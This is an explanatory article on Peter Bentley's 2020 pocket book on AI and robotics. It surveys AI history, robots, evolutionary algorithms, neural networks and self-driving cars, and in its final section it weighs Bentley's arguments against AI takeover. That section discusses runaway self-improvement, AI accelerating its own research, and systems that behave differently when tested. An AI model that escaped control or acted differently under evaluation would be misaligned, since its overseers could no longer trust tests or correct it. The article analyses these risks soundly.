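# Peter Bentley's "10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" (2020)

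## The book, its author and the history of AI it tells

*10 Short Lessons in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020) is a popular introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) and robots by Peter J. Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London (UCL). Its 192 small pages cover topics from the self-moving devices of antiquity to the prospect of a machine with general intelligence. Two years earlier, Bentley argued in an essay for the European Parliament that fears of an AI takeover are misplaced.

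Michael O'Mara Books published the hardback in London in June 2020. The usual date is 11 June, though the bookseller Schweitzer gives 25 June. Johns Hopkins University Press published the American edition that autumn as *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics: Ten Short Lessons*. Goodreads dates a Kindle edition to 8 September, while Schweitzer dates the paperback to 3 November. The book belongs to Pocket Einstein, a series of pocket-sized guides in which a specialist divides a science into ten lessons. Johns Hopkins describes the intended reader as "the nonscientist". Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book for the Popular Science Books site (2020), thought Bentley was addressing adults but that an interested teenager could read it comfortably.

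### Some terms

In *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, the National Research Council defined AI as the part of computer science that designs systems with the characteristics people associate with human intelligence: understanding language, learning, reasoning and solving problems. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves by adjusting itself to examples or experience, so a programmer doesn't have to write every rule.

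Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. A program that only plays chess, however well, is AI but not AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. These distinctions matter because someone can expect AGI but doubt that superintelligence will follow, or expect both but doubt that either would lead to a takeover.

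### The author

Bentley earned a degree in computer science with artificial intelligence in 1993 and a doctorate in 1996, at the age of 24, according to Rise of AI's conference biography, *Prof. Dr. Peter Bentley*. For his doctorate, he worked on getting computers to design solid objects with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps, varies and recombines the better candidate solutions over many generations. He has stayed close to that idea at UCL, where he runs a group on what he calls digital biology, computing that borrows its methods from evolution, the growth of embryos, immune systems and swarms. He has applied these methods to robot control, fraud detection and musical composition, among other things.

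He has also worked in industry, as chief technology officer of an AI company called Braintree, co-founder of the online marketplace Kazoova and visiting professor at Autodesk, which makes design software. Autodesk's biography, *Peter Bentley*, credits him with more than 300 scientific papers and nine books, five of them popular science. His earlier popular books include *Digital Biology*, *The Undercover Scientist* and *Digitized*. He therefore had experience writing for general readers before *10 Short Lessons*, though his research specialty was somewhat removed from the neural networks then dominating the news. He is modest about his expertise, writing on a book-recommendation site, "I still think I know nothing at all about real or artificial intelligence," before asking whether anyone does.

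### The ten lessons

Bentley, in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, gives the lessons titles that sound like proverbs or self-help advice. The subheadings make clear what each is about:

1. *A Journey of a Thousand Miles Begins with a Single Step*: the history of AI and robots.
2. *Choose the Right Path*: symbolic AI, which works by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things.
3. *We All Fall Down*: robots that move about in the real world, self-driving vehicles included.
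4. *Find the Right Answer*: evolutionary algorithms, and computers that design things.
5. *Understand Your World*: sensing, computer vision, and racial bias in AI.
6. *Change for the Better*: machine learning.
7. *Communication Is Key*: human language, and why computers find conversation hard.
8. *Re-imagine Reality*: computer simulation.
9. *Feel Better*: emotion, and robots meant for human company.
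10. *Know Yourself*: AGI, attempts to simulate brains, and the future of AI.

A glossary and a list of further reading follow. Lesson 4 is closest to Bentley's own research, and few introductions of this length give evolution a whole chapter alongside vision and language.

### From automata to Dartmouth

Lesson 1 has four parts: "Ancient robots", "The birth of AI and robotics", "The rise and fall of AI" and "The rebirth". Historians and official reports cover the same history in more detail than a pocket guide can.

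The idea of a machine that acts by itself is older than any such machine. Baines (2024), writing for Gresham College, traces it to Homer's *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus makes golden tripods that move by themselves, bellows that work unattended, and golden servants who look like living girls and have *noos*, or intelligence. In the third century BCE, Greek engineers began to drive real mechanisms with water and compressed air. *Digital People* (2004), from the National Academies Press, singles out Philon of Byzantium and Heron of Alexandria, who used flowing liquids and falling objects to produce controlled motion, some of it for the stage. They could build the movement in Homer's story, but nobody knew how to build the intelligence.

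That became possible only with the electronic computer. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, described how to program a computer to play chess. His work inspired a younger mathematician, John McCarthy. In September 1955 McCarthy and Shannon, with Marvin Minsky and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research at Dartmouth College. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The foundation had doubts but gave $7,500.

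The field of AI conventionally dates from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported there on work that produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. A year later they ran the General Problem Solver, which tackled a range of puzzles with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save effort but can fail.

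Substantial funding began in 1962, when the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for information processing. Its funding turned a few small projects into large laboratories. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives attached. The Stanford Research Institute used its funding to build Shakey, a mobile robot, which required basic research on planning and machine vision. According to the National Research Council, early successes led the researchers to bold visions, which grew into excessive claims as they reached the public.

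### The two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI collapses after promises go unmet. In a 2023 Goodreads review, S. A. Reidman considered the account of two winters and a present "AI summer" the book's most significant idea. An archived version of the Wikipedia article *AI winter* dates the winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93, with several smaller episodes around them.

The earliest of those episodes concerned machine translation. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer turning a small, carefully restricted set of Russian sentences into readable English. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which all had Russian documents to translate, paid for a decade of further work. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the research.

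Its report of November 1966 was damning. Hutchins (1996) sets out the findings in *ALPAC*, a close reading of the text. Readers needed about twice as long for raw machine output as for a good human translation. When editors cleaned up the output, the result could cost more than having a person translate from the start. At one air force unit, machine translation took 109 days, compared with at least 65 for outside contractors. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and no pressing need for it, since the government already had more translators than vacancies.

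In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put the government's spending over ten years at some $20 million. Hutchins thinks the amount spent on translation research in the United States was nearer $12–13 million, because the total included computer equipment, work abroad and the cost of the committee. He also faults the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some still experimental, with a demonstration built to handle a few chosen sentences, but he grants that the translations were poor. Substantial American funding stopped for many years, although a few projects survived into the 1970s, and some of the best-known projects had lost their funding before the committee reported.

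A report by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill set back AI research in Britain. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and asked him for an outsider's opinion, which he prepared in two months. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which the council published with replies from researchers, he wrote that most people in the field admitted to disappointment with the past twenty-five years. Programs could recognise speech only within a tiny vocabulary, and recognising handwriting seemed out of reach. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of plainly different shapes. Respected scientists were still writing to him about an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

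Lighthill listed failures and offered a general cause for them, which he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program must find the right sequence of steps and has ten options at each one. Five steps give 100,000 sequences to check, ten steps give ten billion, and twenty give a one followed by twenty zeros. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. A method that works well on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one, and better hardware helps little. Lighthill observed that the programs that did work were those into which people had put a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. He saw this as a serious setback for anyone hoping for general methods.

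He spoke well of industrial automation and computer models of the brain. He criticised the work in between, above all building robots, and doubted that AI was a coherent field at all. The report led the British academic establishment, including its funders, to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade. Research continued, but the next large programme grew out of a review held in September 1982. In the United States, DARPA became frustrated with a speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon University and cut its support for academic AI in 1973–74.

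Lighthill had been discouraged that programs needed detailed human knowledge, but AI recovered in the 1980s as companies sold programs with that knowledge built in. These expert systems applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists to tasks such as diagnosing a fault or configuring an order. Many developers wrote them in Lisp, McCarthy's programming language, and several firms sold expensive computers designed to run it. DARPA also came back with a programme that ran from 1983 to 1993, whose history Roland and Shiman (2002) tell in *Strategic Computing*. The programme's early plans included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

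Commercial AI failed first, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them. Expert systems were costly to keep up to date and failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. In 1988 the Strategic Computing programme cancelled new spending on AI. This second collapse had less to do with the combinatorial explosion than with the labour of writing knowledge down by hand, a problem that more searching would not have solved.

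### The rebirth, and the moment of publication

AI's revival came mostly from machine learning, which gets its knowledge from data instead of from interviews with experts. Its most successful form was the neural network, a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted by training on examples. Researchers had largely dropped the approach around 1970, but it began to succeed with far more data and much faster chips. In 2012 a neural network beat every rival by a wide margin in a photograph-labelling contest, and in 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go.

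Bentley's book came out during an AI summer, just before the largest change of that period. On 28 May 2020, two weeks before the British edition, OpenAI researchers released the paper on GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic when given a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task. The book must have been at the printer's by then. ChatGPT, which made a descendant of GPT-3 available to the general public, followed on 30 November 2022.

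By December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. More than a billion people use AI.

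## How the book explains AI and robots, and the limits it finds

Lessons 2 to 9 cover the main ways of building AI and robots. Steve Kimmins, an engineer who knew nothing about AI before reading the book, reviewed it on the Goodreads page for the Turkish edition, *Yapay Zeka ve Robotik*. He found that it mainly discusses algorithms and explains the key terms, but covers nothing in much detail. He wrote that even the material on robots is far more about how they navigate and interact with people than about how to build one. Clegg, in his Popular Science Books review, thought Bentley was positive about the field but clear about some of its shortcomings.

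### Symbolic AI and the Chinese room

The book distributor Woodslane lists four parts for Lesson 2: "Symbolic AI", "Chinese room", "Searching logic" and "Storing knowledge". In symbolic AI, a programmer might enter the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, along with the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The program applies the rule to the facts and derives that Ann is Cal's grandparent. The program would work just as well if the programmer replaced every word with a number.

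A program also has to search in order to act. The robot Shakey used a planner called STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. STRIPS stores each action with the conditions it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, pushing a box into the next room requires the robot to be beside the box and the door to be open. Afterwards the box is in the new room and no longer in the old one. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and Lighthill's combinatorial explosion limits how long that sequence can be.

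STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts on its lists. This is a practical way around the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. A system that reasons by pure logic can't assume that pushing a box leaves the walls the same color unless someone has written that down. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2019) call this kind of robot control brittle, partly because of the frame problem and partly because the planner treats anything missing from its model as false. If someone shuts the door halfway through the plan, the rest is useless until the robot senses the change and plans again.

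The Chinese room, from John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), is a different sort of objection. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program, however good, can't be enough for understanding.

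Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics can say that this begs the question, since the man might carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. Much depends on how far we trust our intuition about a rulebook that would have to be unimaginably large. Other critics suggested giving the program a camera and limbs to connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle thought the camera would only supply more symbols.

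Even if Searle is right, his argument puts no limit on what AI can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are all correct. He also accepted that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. He denied only that a program was enough by itself to produce thought.

### Robots that react

Lesson 3 has a part called "Elephants don't play chess", after a paper by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks (1990) argued that AI should have started with moving and sensing rather than reasoning. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He also considered the objection that symbols were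 the breakthrough that made everything afterwards go quickly, and answered that robots that planned with symbols performed worse than his.

His alternative, behaviour-based robotics, built robots from simple reactions to what they sense, without a detailed internal model of the world. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and complete, and the robot only has to sense it often enough. He built the reactions in layers, each connecting sensors to motors, and could add a layer without rewriting those beneath.

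His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

- The lowest treated every sonar echo as a push away from the obstacle, weakening with the square of the distance. Allen added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction, and a reflex stopped it if something was right in front.
- The middle layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so, which made the robot wander.
- The top layer picked a distant place and headed for it, correcting course as the avoidance layer pushed the robot aside.

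A later robot, Herbert, went into people's offices and took empty drink cans from their desks. The part that found a can lined the robot up with it but sent no signal to the arm, which began to move when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

Brooks's line about elephants answered people who asked whether such robots could ever do more intellectual tasks. He thought it unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it can't play chess. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it doesn't show that the approach leads to chess. He admitted that he was only hoping it would, as symbolic AI researchers were hoping that their methods would work outside tidy problems. He didn't yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate, or how to automate building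 them.

He also did not reject internal models altogether. His robot Toto built a map from landmarks, using a separate small behaviour to represent each place. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of the debate, quotes his complaint that critics had misread him on this, since he had always allowed "partial models of the world".

### Self-driving cars

Lesson 3 also covers self-driving vehicles. According to Clegg, Bentley mentions that people could take a long time to accept them.

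The technology has advanced quickly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those were in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had reached 14 cities by early September. Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride from 14 October. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

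Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo did the comparison itself, but it uses crash reports required by law and publishes the data for others to check. The human figures come from police records, which miss some crashes. Waymo corrected for this when counting injuries of any kind but not serious ones, so the 95% may be slightly low.

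The evidence is strong that the cars are safer on the streets where they run, but it doesn't show much about driving elsewhere. Analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human figures leave out freeways. Deaths are also too rare to judge separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would have had only three or four over Waymo's distance.

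Public opinion has hardly followed:

- In a survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier, and six in ten were afraid to ride in one, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025).
- Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, though more comfortable with fully automated trains.
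- In Los Angeles County, where Waymo is well established, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless taxi, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).
- Britons were the most wary of eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy.

Bentley's caution about acceptance has therefore held up so far, at least in polls. Most respondents have probably never been in one of these cars, but a growing number of the people who can hail one are doing so.

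Self-driving cars leave the argument between Brooks and the planners unresolved. Waymo depends on detailed maps, the kind of stored model Brooks tried to do without. The London company Wayve instead trains a neural network on camera data and driving experience, without detailed maps or hand-written driving rules.

### Evolutionary algorithms

Lesson 4 is about evolutionary algorithms, Bentley's own field. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began using them on fluid flow problems in 1960s Germany, rolling dice to choose the variations.

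A small example can be done by hand. Let each candidate be a string of eight 0s and 1s, and let the fitness function, the score that decides which candidates to keep, be the number of 1s. In each generation:

1. Selection keeps the two best strings and discards the other two.
2. Crossover cuts both survivors at the same random point and swaps their tails, which makes two children.
3. Mutation flips one random bit in each child.

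The starting strings are 11010110 (score 5), 10110100 (4), 01100010 (3) and 00010001 (2). The first two survive. If they swap all the bits after the second, their children are 11110100 and 10010110. If mutation then flips the last bit of the first child and the first bit of the second, they become 11110101, which scores 6, and 00010110, which scores 3.

In the next generation, the parents are 11110101 and 11010110. A cut after the sixth bit gives 11110110 and 11010101. Flipping the fifth bit of the first produces 11111110, which scores 7, and flipping the second bit of the other produces 10010101, which scores 4.

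| Start | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 11010110 (5) | 11110101 (6) | 11111110 (7) |
| 10110100 (4) | 11010110 (5) | 11110101 (6) |
| 01100010 (3) | 10110100 (4) | 11010110 (5) |
| 00010001 (2) | 00010110 (3) | 10010101 (4) |
| Average 3.5 | Average 4.5 | Average 5.5 |

Both of the original survivors had a 0 in the fifth and eighth places, so crossover could not have put a 1 in either place. Selection had removed the only string with a 1 at the end, and mutation had to restore that 1. The flips were lucky, since the first had a three in eight chance of improving its string and the second only two in eight. But bad flips do little harm, because selection removes them later. In the third generation, a cut after the seventh bit could join 1111111 to a final 1 and reach the perfect score without mutation.

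The method is useful for problems harder than finding eight 1s, where people can score a design, such as the shape of an aerial, but don't know how to produce a good one. It has two main weaknesses. First, the search can get stuck. If the string of eight 0s scored 9 and everything else stayed the same, the population above would still climb towards eight 1s and almost certainly miss the better answer, because every step towards it except the last lowers the score. Second, scoring can take a long time, since a real problem may need thousands of candidates.

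Testing candidate designs is especially demanding for robots, which Lesson 4 covers in a part called "Evolving robots". Someone has to build and run each candidate, or simulate it and risk a design that works only in the simulation. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) wrote that evolving real robots fully was still the biggest challenge, as it had been twenty years earlier. He also thought that people overlooked how much energy artificial evolution uses.

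### Neural networks and their training data

Clegg found the book's explanation of neural networks a bit too simple to make clear what is going on. The calculation in a single unit is short. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. With two inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

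A common choice for f is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the total in the brackets. This function turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights 0.5 and −1, and the bias 0. The total is 0 and the output 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the output is too low. Training uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error (here, half the square of the difference), then moves each weight in the direction that reduces it. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.75 and −0.875 and the bias becomes 0.125. The total is now 0.75 and the output about 0.68. The weight on the larger input moved twice as far because it had twice the effect on the result.

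A single unit can only divide its inputs with a straight line, so it can't learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in 1969. Layers of units overcome them, and a method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, working backwards from the output. In large networks, this is repeated for billions of weights.

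Kimmins was most interested in networks that develop their own structure through a kind of evolution. The evolving string describes the network's layers and connections, and the fitness function measures how well the network performs after training. This removes some of the guesswork from designing a network, but scoring each one may require training it in full.

A network learns whatever patterns are in its examples, including unfair ones. Lesson 5 ends with a part on this problem, called "Racist computers?". If nearly all the faces in a training set are white, a network can do badly on everyone else and still make very few errors overall, so training will barely correct the problem. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned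 women. More balanced data helps with faces, but it helps less when the examples record unfair decisions, such as past hiring, because the network is then reproducing those decisions accurately. Bentley recommends Robert Elliott Smith's *Rage Inside the Machine*, on the prejudice of algorithms, to anyone who wants to understand what can go wrong with AI.

### Simulation

Lesson 8 covers computer simulation, including cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow the same rule. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, an empty cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. This rule produces shapes that crawl across the grid, though it includes nothing about movement.

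Kimmins, an engineer, didn't count simulation as AI, and he thought the book understated how far simulation dominates engineering design. Simulation and AI have since grown closer. In 2026 Waymo adopted a neural network that generates realistic driving scenes to test its software on events too rare to wait for, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

### Language and emotion

Lesson 7 covers the rules of language and then corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. Hand-written grammar fails on sentences that depend on knowledge of the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader knows that "it" is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase, though the grammar is the same. Counting which words often occur together doesn't help much either.

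Language models got past this by training very large neural networks to predict the next piece of a text, which rewards them for learning anything that improves the prediction, including facts about suitcases. This part of the book has dated most. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time. By 2026 people routinely talk to models, aloud or in writing, about almost any subject, and use them to translate and to write programs. The models still sometimes state falsehoods fluently. Searle's argument about whether programs understand what they write applies to them exactly as it did to the programs of 1980. Their success doesn't count against it, because he had assumed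 success from the start.

Lesson 9 covers emotion, with parts on social robots and "Caring AI". One approach trains a network to label faces as angry, sad or happy, but faces are poor evidence of emotion. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they aren't. A network could therefore recognize every scowl and still be wrong about what people feel.

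More of the progress has come in language. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues took 195 medical questions from an online forum and had health professionals compare doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The health professionals rated 45% of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers who wrote much shorter answers, and the patients didn't do the rating. Still, writing a kind reply no longer looks like the hard part, and a companion robot can now use the same sort of model for conversation.

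## Why Bentley thinks AI will not take over

The book's last lesson, "Know Yourself", covers AGI, attempts to simulate brains and the future of AI. According to S. A. Reidman's review of the American edition, Bentley quotes a 2014 warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last" unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

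Kimmins wrote on Goodreads that Bentley doesn't expect a "Terminator style apocalypse" any time soon. Bentley is cynical about such forecasts, including a recent one for about 2045, because earlier enthusiasts also promised too much and AI winters followed. Kimmins added that the book covers some of AI's dangers as well as its benefits.

On this account, Bentley mainly doubts in the book that superintelligence is close. In his 2018 essay, he goes much further and argues that runaway AI, which improves itself repeatedly until people can no longer control it, will never happen.

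### The workshop and the essay

The essay grew out of a workshop on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI, held at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. The psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture on human progress. Four panellists followed: Bentley, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, the statistician Olle Häggström and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. According to Boucher and Lawrie's summary in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (2017), Bentley argued that AI is good at specific tasks but will never have the general intelligence to seriously threaten humanity.

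The panellists then wrote up their views, and the Parliament published them the following March as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). The Spanish edition is Bentley, Brundage and colleagues' *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018). Bentley's essay in the collection is titled "The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence: Dispelling Common Myths".

Bentley begins by separating real AI from fictional AI. Real AI consists of specialised programs such as voice assistants, fraud detectors and police number-plate readers. He compares them to gears and springs: a loose spring can break a machine, but it can't turn into a killer robot. He considers the superintelligence that kills everyone to be fiction, and offers three "laws" to explain why. He calls them a simplified summary of decades of research, so they are generalisations, not proofs.

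### Does intelligence need a challenge?

The first law is that challenge produces intelligence. Bentley bases it on research into artificial life, in which computer programs evolve. Because intelligence takes a lot of resources, he thinks it develops only when problems are varied and unpredictable and survival depends on solving them. Most organisms never evolved a brain because they never needed one. A number-plate reader that could modify itself would get no cleverer, because nothing would push it to do anything except read number plates. He concludes that AI will become only as intelligent as people force it to be.

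This conclusion follows only if people have to supply the challenges, but software can supply some of them. In the same week as the workshop, DeepMind published its work on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with the rules and random moves and learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

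Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and people chose the game. AI research is a harder and more important case, because an AI that could improve AI might keep doing so without much help. The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluated the leading AI company. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

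The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI can also speed up researchers more easily than it can replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Models do better at learning a set task. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, identifies three models as the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

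Whether a speed-up leads to runaway AI depends on how quickly each improvement follows the last. Suppose the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then any number of improvements would fit into 24 months, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, progress slows down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but one doubling of the pace isn't enough to show which pattern will hold. The evidence does undermine Bentley's use of his law, because people no longer have to set every challenge themselves, though they still choose the direction of research.

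### Does every problem need its own structure?

The second law is that intelligence needs the right structure. Bentley is answering people who think an AI with more simulated neurons than a brain would be cleverer than a person. He points out that seeing, moving and remembering each use a different arrangement of neurons, and he thinks people will have to invent a new design for each new kind of problem.

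He supports this with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂, the search version states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible problem f, m is the number of different options the method has tried, and d is the list of scores it has found. Averaged over all problems, no method beats any other.

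An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a prize or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher who opens the left box first finds a prize immediately in four of the eight, and so does a searcher who opens the right box first. But if prizes always fill the boxes from the left, only three arrangements contain a prize. Starting on the left then finds one immediately in all three, while starting on the right does so in only one.

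The theorem depends on giving every arrangement equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Real problems have patterns. Objects keep their shape when they move, and sentences follow grammar, so a method that exploits common patterns can do well on many problems. The theorem also applies to brains, so if it ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people. Bentley anticipates this objection by saying that a brain combines many specialised structures. That is a fair point about brains, but a machine could also combine many structures, and training might find them without anyone designing each one.

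He also gave a practical example. No AI in the world, he wrote, could use the same method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, control a robot running down a busy street, wash dishes and plan a company's investments. General-purpose models now handle a good part of this list:

- They can hold spoken conversations.
- The best ones win more than 90% of runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at its basic difficulty, having struggled to beat it six months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
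- On office work such as graphic design and planning research projects, the two leading models scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. An earlier trial by a colleague had ended in failure on every task.

Driving and housework still require specially trained systems, but developers increasingly build these with the same basic method, training a large neural network on examples. Bentley was right that size alone isn't enough, but one method has achieved much more than he expected.

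### Does testing grow exponentially?

The third law is that intelligence needs exhaustive testing. Any small change to a complex design can damage abilities it already had, so engineers have to test everything again. Bentley argues that the testing required grows exponentially, which counteracts the exponential gains in AI that many people expected from faster computers.

Bentley's example is an AI that sorts objects into two classes, such as "road" and "obstacle". If it recognises only ten colours, there are ten kinds of object to test. Each further feature with ten values multiplies that number by ten, so 100 features give 10¹⁰⁰ kinds. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take 10⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Faster computers hardly help, because each extra feature needs a computer ten times faster to finish in the same time, and with speeds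 doubling every 18 months, that takes about five years.

The arithmetic is correct, but engineers can test a random sample instead of every case. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n random tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The formula doesn't include the number of possible cases, so the result is the same however many there are.

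This bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet, so 3,000 tests on dry roads are little evidence of how a car will drive in snow. It no longer applies once engineers change the system, or if the system behaves differently under test. It can also be too weak for rare disasters. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, so Bentley is right that testing is a serious obstacle in such cases.

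The difficulty of testing AI exhaustively is an obstacle to building AI that people can trust, but an AI can be capable without such testing. Human intelligence evolved even though trillions of brains over billions of years come nowhere near 10¹⁰⁰ trials. Someone can still release a capable but poorly tested AI. Bentley quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who found it hard to see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without many tests. One reason, according to Metzinger in the same collection by Bentley and colleagues, is that competition will push developers to sacrifice safety to save time and money, partly by moving research to countries with lax rules.

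### The record of forecasts

Bentley also argued from past predictions that failed. In 1961 Claude Shannon said on television that he expected laboratories to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. More than four decades after that deadline, Bentley wrote that people could barely make a robot walk. He expected the same kind of failure for a 2017 survey forecast, in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

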